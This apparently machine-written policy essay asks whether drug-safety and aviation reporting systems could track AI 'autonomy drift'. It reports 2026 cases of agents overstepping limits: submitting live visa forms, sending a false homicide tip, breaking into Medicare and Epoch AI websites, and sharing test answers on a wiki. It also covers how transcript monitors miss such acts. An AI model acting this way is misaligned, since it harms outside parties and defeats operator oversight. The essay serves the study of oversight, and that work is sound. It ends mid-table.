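# Drug safety monitoring and confidential aviation reporting as models for tracking AI autonomy

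## Drug safety reporting, aviation incident reporting and the question about AI

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already in use. Much of it relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers telling a regulator when something goes wrong after someone takes a drug. American aviation has a comparable system for errors and close calls, the voluntary and confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs. Researchers and policy writers have proposed both as models for monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) products after release.

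Autonomy drift is a gradual, unplanned rise, across releases of AI products, in what the products do without human instruction or approval. It is worth watching for, but it is a slow change in ordinary behaviour and may never cause an accident. Drug regulators and aviation authorities designed their reporting systems for other problems. How well the same methods would track autonomy drift depends on who reports, what counts as reportable, who reads the reports and what anyone can conclude from them.

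### What testing before sale can rule out

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tries it on volunteers in clinical trials. These trials miss some harms because they are limited in size, length and the range of people they enrol, as Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, notes. The limit on size has an exact form. Suppose a drug harms each person who takes it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n people in a trial escape harm is then (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest risk still compatible with a clean trial is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

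Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p.

Under the statistical rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure, for example, rules out a risk above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a smaller risk. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, a trial of that size has a better than one in five chance of finding no cases, yet the drug would injure about 2,500 people once 5 million had taken it. To rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000, the company would have to enrol about 30,000 volunteers and find no cases among them.

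Even this is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody develops the condition for other reasons. If the harm is common, such as a heart attack, a few extra cases among 3,000 people are very hard to tell from those that would have happened anyway.

### Thalidomide

Governments organised this monitoring in response to thalidomide, which caused a common harm rather than a rare one. Doctors in many countries prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. In 1961 an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had congenital malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies ordinarily. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts this letter and a parallel warning from a German paediatrician, Widukind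 Lenz, which reached the public through a Sunday newspaper. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubted that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

At a rate near 20%, a study that followed fourteen exposed pregnancies to birth would have had a 95% chance of including an affected child. The manufacturer did no such study before it put the drug on sale. Thalidomide illustrates that a trial of any size gives no protection to people unlike those in it, which is a different weakness of testing from the one the rule of three describes.

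McBride could compare two rates because he knew roughly how many of his own patients had taken the drug. To get a rate, one divides the number of events by the amount of use, which is called the denominator. A single doctor's report to a national office normally does not include a denominator, and the schemes that followed thalidomide accepted this in exchange for wider coverage. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, giving doctors a yellow form for reporting suspected reactions to any medicine. The World Health Assembly had already passed a resolution in 1963 calling for countries to pass on news of adverse effects quickly. *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders’ Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination* treats that resolution as the first step towards an international programme. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Programme for International Drug Monitoring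 followed in 1968 with 10 member countries and had 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*, a history of the dictionary that the programme uses to code medicines.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 flew into a ridge in Virginia while descending toward Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. An air traffic controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport.

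A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the October incident as "shared within company only". Nobody can know whether a wider warning would have reached the TWA crew in time or changed how they responded to an ambiguous clearance. But United had found the hazard before it killed anyone, and no channel existed for sharing the finding with other airlines.

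Witnesses had already raised the need for a national incident data system in 1958, at the hearings that led to the FAA's creation. Soon after the crash, in May 1975, the FAA opened its own reporting programme. NASA took over receiving the reports in April 1976, under the name ASRS, because the FAA accepted that pilots would hesitate to report their errors to the body that could punish them.

### How a drug report becomes a warning

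Drug safety reports describe adverse events, meaning any harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. This definition is deliberately broad so that the person reporting does not have to prove anything. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) lists the only four elements a valid report needs, which are an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily, while the law requires manufacturers to pass on what they learn. Ball and Dal Pan, both FDA officials, say that industry submits nearly two million reports a year, while members of the public send several hundred thousand directly.

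Reviewers at the regulator then look for signals. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and an event, strong enough to investigate. Software flags combinations of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected, and specialists read the underlying cases. In 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance for the European Parliament* (2026), the European Union's database received nearly 1.8 million reports on medicines already on sale. The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, from the database and from other sources such as scientific journals. The EU's expert safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which the agency had validated 33 and national authorities 27. The database supplied part of the evidence for about 85% of the 60. An assessment can lead to a new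 warning on the label, a restriction on who may take the product or, occasionally, its withdrawal.

### How an ASRS report becomes a warning

ASRS takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and ground staff who were involved in, or saw, a situation they think compromised safety. The system therefore collects near misses and mistakes as well as cases of harm. In return, the FAA offers limited immunity, promising not to penalize someone who reports an unintentional violation under stated conditions.

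As custodian, NASA receives, stores and analyses the reports. An analyst with a background in the relevant branch of aviation reads each one, removes whatever could identify the reporter and codes the rest for a public database, which keeps the reporter's own narrative. If a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts the organisation with authority over it, such as the airport or the aircraft maker, but cannot order a repair. According to its *CALLBACK* newsletter, which shares lessons from the reports with pilots and crews, NASA had sent over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, roughly one for every 280 reports received.

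Drug reports are mostly useful when many of them together show a pattern, but a single aviation report can be useful because a trained person who was there explains how the error came about. For example, one report of the October 1974 incident would have been enough.

### The size of the databases

Almost all the research literature calls the FDA's drug database FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. On 11 March 2026 the agency opened the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and the FDA announcement lists FAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to pet food, in seven separate databases that cost some $37 million a year to run. It planned for AEMS to cover all of its products by the end of May 2026. However, Lakhan, who examined AEMS on its first day, describes it as an interface on top of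 FAERS, which still stores the drug reports. Older findings about FAERS therefore still apply to the drug reports in AEMS.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase, the WHO programme's database. According to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, it held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, about a fifth of them on vaccines. The more recent figure in the table comes from the current text of *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025).

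| Database | Run by | Reports held | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEMS (formerly FAERS), drugs and biologics | FDA | 32.8 million | March 2026 | Lakhan |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency | over 31.2 million, on nearly 17.9 million cases | March 2026 | European Medicines Agency |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO programme | 44 million | January 2026 | *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* |
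| ASRS | NASA | over 2.3 million | April 2026 | NASA |

Adding up the three drug figures could count one patient's reaction three times, because national centres forward their reports to VigiBase and almost a third of the American reports come from abroad. The European row shows that reports can outnumber cases even within a single database, since a follow-up letter about the same patient counts as another report.

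The number of reports does not measure harm. Annual reports to FAERS rose from about 1.2 million in 2014 to nearly 2.4 million in 2022. Lakhan attributes the growth to wider drug use, stricter duties on manufacturers, easier electronic filing and greater awareness, and warns against reading it as a rise in adverse reactions. Many reports are also incomplete, with 38.5% missing the patient's age.

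ASRS is far smaller but busy for its field. It receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month, and a specialist reads each one.

### AI agents and the limits of testing them

An AI model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. An AI product combines a model with other software and offers it to users. The most relevant products here are AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools with limited human direction. An agent asked to fix a fault in a company's website may search the files, edit the code, run it and publish the result, choosing each step as it goes. A release is a new version that the developer makes available. A deployment is the use of that version for real work, either by the developer or by a business that builds its own service on the model. One release can have thousands of deployments, each with its own instructions,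 tools and permissions.

Developers test agents before release by setting them tasks and recording what they do, and the same arithmetic applies as in the drug trial. An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without once acting beyond its instructions may still do so in as many as 1 task in 1,000. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, for example, it could act beyond its instructions up to 1,000 times a day.

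Test tasks cost much less than drug trials, though, so a developer could in principle run three million of them and bring the bound down to one in a million, which no drug company could do with volunteers. For AI, then, sample size is probably a smaller problem than the one thalidomide exposed. The bound holds only for tasks like those in the test and for the version tested. It also assumes that whoever grades the runs would recognise the behaviour.

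*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, warns that businesses adapting a general-purpose model to their own needs can unintentionally weaken its safety features after the original developer has finished testing. The known unknowns in the title are how a model will behave in sensitive settings that people can already name, which a determined developer could test. The unknown unknowns are abilities or uses that nobody foresaw, so no one can write tests for them in advance. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by the same group, makes the case more briefly. It adds that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after deployment and that neither policymakers nor the public can get access to it, a situation that recalls United Airlines in October 1974.

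### Two proposals for AI

Gailmard and colleagues want government to collect adverse-event reports about AI, as the FDA does about drugs. They credit Neel Guha and co-authors, and the US National AI Advisory Committee, with versions of the idea in 2023. Their own contribution is mostly to the design of such a system. They compare 11 existing systems, including FAERS and ASRS, and set out what the founders of a new one would have to decide: which events to report and in what detail, who reports them and how soon, who sees the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They favour building on existing channels, so that an AI failure in a medical device would be reported to the FDA and one in an aircraft to ASRS. They would start with high-severity incidents, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches, because a broad initial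 definition could overwhelm a new agency with trivial reports.

Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had already advocated the aviation model in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. He complained that the AI incident catalogues of the time drew on news stories, and journalists seldom hear of an accident that someone prevented. He proposed giving the people who design, develop and deploy AI systems incentives to report near misses, under voluntary, confidential and non-punitive terms like those in aviation, so that others could learn how someone had averted a serious incident.

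## Autonomy drift and how it differs from an incident

Gailmard and colleagues propose collecting reports of severe AI incidents, and Shrishak proposes collecting near misses. Autonomy drift may produce neither. For example, an AI office assistant might go from sending a tenth of its emails without asking to sending half of them that way a year later. Its behaviour would have changed a great deal, even if every email was correct and every user was glad not to be asked. People often use "autonomy" to mean four different things, and separating them helps show when a change like this would give anyone something to report.

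### Capability, permission, exercised autonomy and overreach

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the tools for it.

Permission is what the agent may do without asking. The developer chooses the product's default permissions, the operator (the business or laboratory running it) writes the agent's instructions, and the user adjusts settings such as approval prompts, which make the agent wait for a click before it acts.

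Exercised autonomy is what an agent does in actual use without a person having instructed or approved that particular step. If a user asks an agent to book a trip and it chooses the airline and fare without checking, those choices count as exercised autonomy because the user only told it to buy a ticket. If a general request counted as instruction for every step that followed, almost nothing would qualify, because nearly everything an agent does goes back to someone's request.

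Overreach is the part of exercised autonomy that falls outside permission.

Drift can occur in exercised autonomy as a whole or in overreach alone. Only overreach looks like an incident, because it requires the agent to exceed a limit that someone set.

Drift is also unplanned by definition, meaning that nobody chose the rise in autonomy. It may be a side effect of training the model for some other purpose, or the combined result of small choices by thousands of users. If a developer announces that the next version will send routine emails by itself, the rise is planned, and customers can refuse it.

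### A model that can do longer tasks

An operator replaces a model that can finish an hour's work with one that can finish a day's work, and keeps the same instructions, tools and approval prompts. At first, only capability has risen. If staff keep assigning hour-long tasks, autonomy does not drift.

Incident reports probably won't capture autonomy drift. Suppose an agent makes one choice of its own for every five minutes of work, measured by how long a person would take. An hour-long task then contains 12 such choices and an eight-hour task contains 96, each after a single instruction. Nobody has changed a setting and the agent has broken no rules, but it now makes eight times as many decisions before a person gives the next instruction. A test score for longer tasks shows only that this could happen, so someone would have to look at the tasks people hand over to find out whether it has.

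### An assistant that starts sending what it used to draft

An email assistant writes replies and leaves them in the drafts folder. After an update, it sends some of them. Its capability has not changed, since it always had access to the send button.

The same email to the same person could be overreach or within the assistant's permission, depending on how the operator worded the instruction. If the instruction was to draft replies for review, the first email the assistant sends is overreach. If it was to handle routine correspondence, both drafting and sending are allowed, and the update has increased the autonomy the assistant exercises within its permission.

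Real models have done something similar. In February 2026, NDTV reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without human permission during the company's own tests. Anthropic could call those emails unauthorised because it had some idea of what it had authorised. Many businesses that deploy an assistant with a one-line instruction have not thought through what it is allowed to do.

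### Users who switch off approval prompts

In this case the model does not change. Each approval prompt takes the user a few seconds, and she nearly always says yes. After some weeks she ticks the box that stops the prompts. Because she has widened the agent's permission, its exercised autonomy rises but its overreach does not.

The agent's actions should still count as unapproved even though she approved everything in advance. People used to catch mistakes by reading each email before it went out, and her general consent doesn't replace that check. If general consent counted as approval, measured autonomy would fall towards zero just as the human checks disappeared.

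It is less clear whether this counts as drift "across releases", because users cause it, not the model. It seems right to include it, since users may well relax their settings because newer releases have given them less trouble. Explaining such a rise would then require a record of the settings as well as of the agent's behaviour.

Wider permission also makes overreach rarer, because an action that broke the rules last month is now allowed. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 consequential actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

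| Stage | Instructed or approved | Unasked, within permission | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 900 | 95 | 5 |
| Second release, same settings | 700 | 295 | 5 |
| Second release, most prompts off | 300 | 698 | 2 |

Exercised autonomy, the sum of the last two columns, rises from 10% of actions to 30% and then to 70%. Someone who counted only overreach would see no change at first and then an improvement of more than half.

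### The visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In an evaluation, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, when the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. It did so several times in the same evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of most organisations involved, partly at their request.

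The State Department separately said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications on its live site. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the two accounts as one episode. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said its systems had not been compromised. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, which is probably an error.

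This is overreach. Filling in a web form is an ordinary capability for an agent, but the task covered only a practice copy. It is not evidence of drift, because this was a research model under test rather than a series of products on sale. The rise from one application in May to 19 in August also means little without knowing how many times Anthropic ran the test each month.

Two more cases from the same disclosure show how much the label of overreach depends on what the operator had ruled out. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes both, which involve a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one, Anthropic had told the model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it anyway, several times, apparently because it expected the last button to lead to another confirmation page. This is overreach even if it was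 an honest mistake, because the definition does not depend on why the agent exceeded its limits.

The other case is harder to classify because no written rule forbade what the model did. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a suspect. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Nobody at Anthropic would have agreed to the tip if asked, so overreach has to include limits that an operator never wrote down because they were too obvious. Deciding what was obvious takes judgement, and two people reading the same transcript may disagree.

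### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The three were the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance includes definitions that come close to the idea of overreach.

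*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and the operator must have imposed them "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An incident may happen during development, testing or customer use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

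"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a webpage that the agent reads (prompt injection) or deliberately builds a secret trigger into the model, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. An article in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. It also distinguishes a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, which need not involve hacking. An unauthorised message to an outsider or an unauthorised payment would qualify.

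A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The research model's attempt to reach the live visa form would probably have been a near-miss if the network had blocked it.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the wording supports him. The model went beyond the scope of its task by using the live site, which nobody had told it to do. The word "significant" may not apply, because the forms were incomplete and the department processed none of them. Every reporting scheme also has to decide how serious an event must be before anyone should report it, but that is a separate problem. The word "implicit" helps classify the Philadelphia tip, because it covers limits that the operator never spelled out.

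Most of the other changes described above fall outside the definition. An agent that makes 96 choices where it used to make 12 has not compromised any control, nor has an agent whose user switched off the prompts. The email assistant meets the definition only if its operator had asked for drafts and the emails it sent were significant.

Excluding adversaries mostly helps anyone looking for drift, because a wave of attacks could otherwise look like a change in the product. But if a new release obeys planted commands more often than the old one did, a count of control incidents would not show the resulting increase in actions that nobody in the operator's business asked for.

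The agencies' own term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". They use it because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes. The order gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one, according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which would include an email spam filter. Superintelligence ordinarily means a machine that outdoes people at every cognitive task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that the new name invites confusion.

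The change of name from "AI" to "SI" can make one subject look like two. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, used the older name. NIST's report on that workshop, published in November, was titled *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI incident" in that report is also much broader than "control incident", since it includes attacks on AI systems and harm from people who misuse them. A count of SI incidents would therefore be a poor measure of how often agents overreach.

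### A change with no injured party

A patient who has a drug reaction or a pilot who has a close call has a reason to report it, because it was something they did not want. When an AI system gains autonomy and people welcome the change, there may be no injured party and nobody who thinks it worth reporting.

A report about the assistant that now sends routine emails on its own would have only two of the four elements of a valid drug report. It would name a product, and the user could be the reporter, but it would have no patient and no reaction. ASRS has broader criteria, since pilots can report any situation they think compromised safety. But the assistant's user doesn't think anything compromised safety, because as far as she can tell the product got better.

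Autonomy drift is also hard to notice because it is gradual. If an assistant sends two more emails a week on its own after each update, the user may not notice any one increase, though she might have objected if the whole change had come at once. William McBride could recognise the danger of thalidomide because the malformations were severe and he knew roughly how rare they normally were. Few people know how many unrequested actions are normal for the software they use.

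Even overreach can go unreported. The government learned about the visa forms from Anthropic, so a reporting scheme that waited for complaints might have received none about them. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the false tip on 18 July, but the police learned where it came from only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. In a passage that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the stored records of what its models did. An earlier search, for more serious events in cybersecurity tests, covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

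Autonomy drift arguably doesn't need monitoring. People let agents do more because it saves them work, and treating every such change as a warning would record ordinary progress as a hazard. If nobody is worse off, it is unclear what monitoring would protect.

Drift matters mainly because an agent that takes more actions without asking makes more unchecked errors, even if it is just as reliable as before. Suppose an agent makes one error in every 1,000 actions. If it takes 100 actions a day without asking, an unchecked error gets through about every ten days. If it takes 1,000, one gets through about every day. Users save time every day but notice errors only occasionally, and some of the errors affect other people, such as the officers who read tips about a homicide.

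The case for leaving users alone is strong for errors that do little harm and are easy to undo, such as a badly worded draft, but weaker for payments, deleted files and messages to the authorities, which are hard to take back. A modest rise in unrequested payments could therefore matter more than a large rise in unrequested drafts, and a single figure for "autonomy" would hide the difference.

### When near misses would reveal drift

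Supporters of the aviation model reply that, like drift, a near miss can occur without a victim, and that near misses tend to come before accidents. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what almost fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. By this reasoning, an agent that takes more steps on its own will run into its limits more often, so blocked attempts would accumulate before a serious one got through.

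This can be put as a small formula. Let U be the number of unasked actions in some period and q the chance that any one of them runs into a limit without getting past it. The expected number of near misses is then

N = U × q.

If q stays the same, near misses rise in proportion to exercised autonomy, so counting them is a fair substitute for measuring it. This works only while the limits don't change and someone records each time a limit holds.

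The most important limits in aviation are fixed. The ridge in Virginia was the same height in December 1974 as in October, so the lesson of the United crew's close call still applied to other pilots. But the limits on an AI agent are instructions and settings, which people change often.

The visa test is the strongest example for the reply. Suppose Anthropic had blocked the live site and run the test on each new model with the same instructions and number of runs. If one model tried to reach the real form 20 times and its successor tried 60 times, the company would have early evidence of drift in overreach without any visa officer receiving anything. Likewise, if an operator tells an email assistant only to draft and disables the send button, a growing number of attempts to send would reveal the change before any email went out.

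An instruction to handle routine correspondence, however, sets no limit that the assistant could exceed. The assistant could go from sending a tenth of the emails to sending nearly all of them without a near miss.

The approval prompts are the most awkward case for the near-miss argument. While the prompts are on, a user can click "no" to stop an action she doesn't want, and a record of her refusals would be a good source of near misses. Once she turns the prompts off, she has nothing to refuse, so recorded near misses fall to zero just as exercised autonomy jumps. Anyone watching only the near misses would conclude that the agent had become safer.

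The same thing can happen without a change of settings if developers get better at keeping agents within their limits. Suppose unasked actions double from 10,000 to 20,000 a week while q falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. Near misses then drop from ten a week to five. The developer has made a real improvement, but the agent is also doing twice as much on its own.

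## Who is in a position to notice and report

A near miss reaches a database only if somebody notices it and reports it. In aviation, that person is often the one who made the mistake. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out within minutes from an instrument, an alarm or a controller. She knows which clearance she heard and how she understood it. She also has a personal stake in safety, because she was on the aircraft and may fly the same approach again.

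A flight crew that misreads a clearance and lands safely may never learn of the mistake. Noticing harm from a drug is even harder for a doctor, because the symptom could have a dozen causes and the doctor has to think of the drug as one of them. That is easy when a rash appears the day after a patient starts an antibiotic, but much harder when a 70-year-old man has a heart attack after a year on a painkiller.

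### What patients add

Patients know when they took the drug and how they felt afterwards, though they usually know less than a doctor about what else might explain those feelings. Regulators worried for years that patient reports would add noise, and Britain did not accept them nationally until 2005, four decades after the Yellow Card scheme began.

*Evaluation of Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals, all sent in over two years. The patients' reports typically listed more suspected reactions, described them in more detail and more often explained how the reaction had affected the person's life. The researchers searched for signals in the professionals' reports alone and then in both sets combined. The combined set produced more potential signals, including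 47 serious reactions that the official product information did not mention. Some signals from the professionals' reports no longer appeared in the combined set, but these were fewer than the new ones. The signals were statistical leads, and the study did not establish that the drugs had caused the reactions.

The ordinary user is the nearest equivalent in AI to the patient in drug safety monitoring. If an assistant started answering emails by itself, a security specialist would probably ignore it, but the user might mention that she no longer knows what has been sent in her name. That would be a fair description of autonomy drift, even if she had never heard the term.

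### How much goes unreported

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for reactions, for example by going through patients' records, and then checked how many had been reported to the official scheme. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

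That range matters for estimating the number of reactions from the number of reports. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report represents between five and six reactions, while at 98% it represents 50. The figures also cover only reactions that the researchers found, so a harm that nobody connected with a drug is missing from both the count of reactions and the count of reports.

Even serious reactions typically went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. In the 19 studies that followed a particular drug and a particular serious reaction, the median was 85%.

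*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 65 studies, examines why doctors don't report. Ignorance, chiefly the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes putting off the report, appeared in 85%. Just under half mentioned the belief that any drug on the market must be safe, and a similar share mentioned fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. In a third, doctors felt unable to tell whether the drug was responsible. These percentages are shares of studies, not of doctors, so they show how widely each reason was found but not how many reports each reason prevented.

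All of these reasons would apply to someone using an AI agent. She may think an email the agent sent without being asked is too trivial to report, assume that a large company's product is meant to behave that way, or wonder whether her own instruction caused it.

Losses at each stage also compound. Suppose people notice half of all events, connect 40% of those with the product and report 30% of what they connect. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so 6% of events reach the database, the same share as in Hazell and Shakir's median study. These percentages are invented, but in any such chain a shorter form or a reminder can raise only the last one, the reporting rate. With autonomy drift, which users may neither notice nor mind, most losses come at the first two stages, where a better form would do little.

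### Who can see what an AI agent did

The user who delegated a task is the best judge of whether an unrequested action was welcome, because only she knows what she wanted. But she delegated the task to avoid watching it, so she sees the booked flight or the finished spreadsheet and rarely the steps in between. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives an extreme example in which testers acting as attackers used a planted email to extract sensitive information through Microsoft's Copilot agent without the user's knowledge. That would not count as a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent, but an agent acting on its own initiative could be just as hard for the user to notice.

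The developer's monitors can check every step in the transcripts the company keeps, but they can only infer what the user wanted, and they detect only what they were set up to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which detects a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier is unlikely to flag an assistant that sends a polite, accurate email its user would have liked to read first.

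Monitors can also be switched off or pointed at the wrong records. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests ran without the monitoring Anthropic normally applies to released models. Anthropic began the review that found the first incidents only on 23 July 2026, and the earliest of those it disclosed that month dated from April. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search found a case from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Still, only the developer can compare one release with the next across thousands of users, so it is best placed to see drift if it looks for it.

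An evaluator, meaning a person or organisation that tests models, knows what the model was asked to do because it wrote the task. It can also keep the whole transcript and give the same task to the next release. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it discovered during a routine cybersecurity evaluation that agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a poor guide to how often a customer's assistant goes beyond its instructions. An evaluator that finds such an incident has usually helped to cause it, so it has some reason not to report it.

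The outside party, such as a police force whose website receives a form, sees little beyond the effect. It does not have the agent's instructions and often can't tell that the sender was an agent. Strangers with no stake sometimes see more. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to swap answers during a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The volunteers could find these sites because the agents had left messages in public, which an agent working inside a company's email system would not do.

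### Three cases from 2026

In the first case, the false homicide tip, the police had the submission from the start. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that they found it in their records after Anthropic told them about it. Nothing in the submission suggested that a machine had sent it. The contact fields were blank, but they were optional, and police websites normally receive anonymous tips.

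Anthropic also had the transcript all along. It began reading its evaluation records in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, admitted that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. So a competitor's incident prompted the search that found the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, in a statement carried in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

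The Australian case involved an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company found the episode in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, about four weeks later, as documents tabled in the Australian parliament show. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They took another four days to confirm the weakness.

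Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency presumably had some trace of the intrusion, since its security team later went through its logs to check OpenAI's account of what happened. As in Philadelphia, the agency had records but no reason to look at them before then.

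In the third case, in October, an AI safety company called Trajectory Labs was testing how agents would respond to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to made-up problems, supposedly from a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them not to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes this episode and two others later that month, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. It reports that nobody's private data was accessed.

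Epoch AI noticed the first wave on its own, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* and Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. The wave would have been hard to miss, because the agents sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours to a decoy that Epoch AI had set up. Trajectory Labs found out separately by reading its transcripts and contacted Epoch AI the next morning. Epoch AI still had to rely on Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

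| Case | Agent acted | Who noticed first | When the affected party learned the source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | The Pulse of NH |
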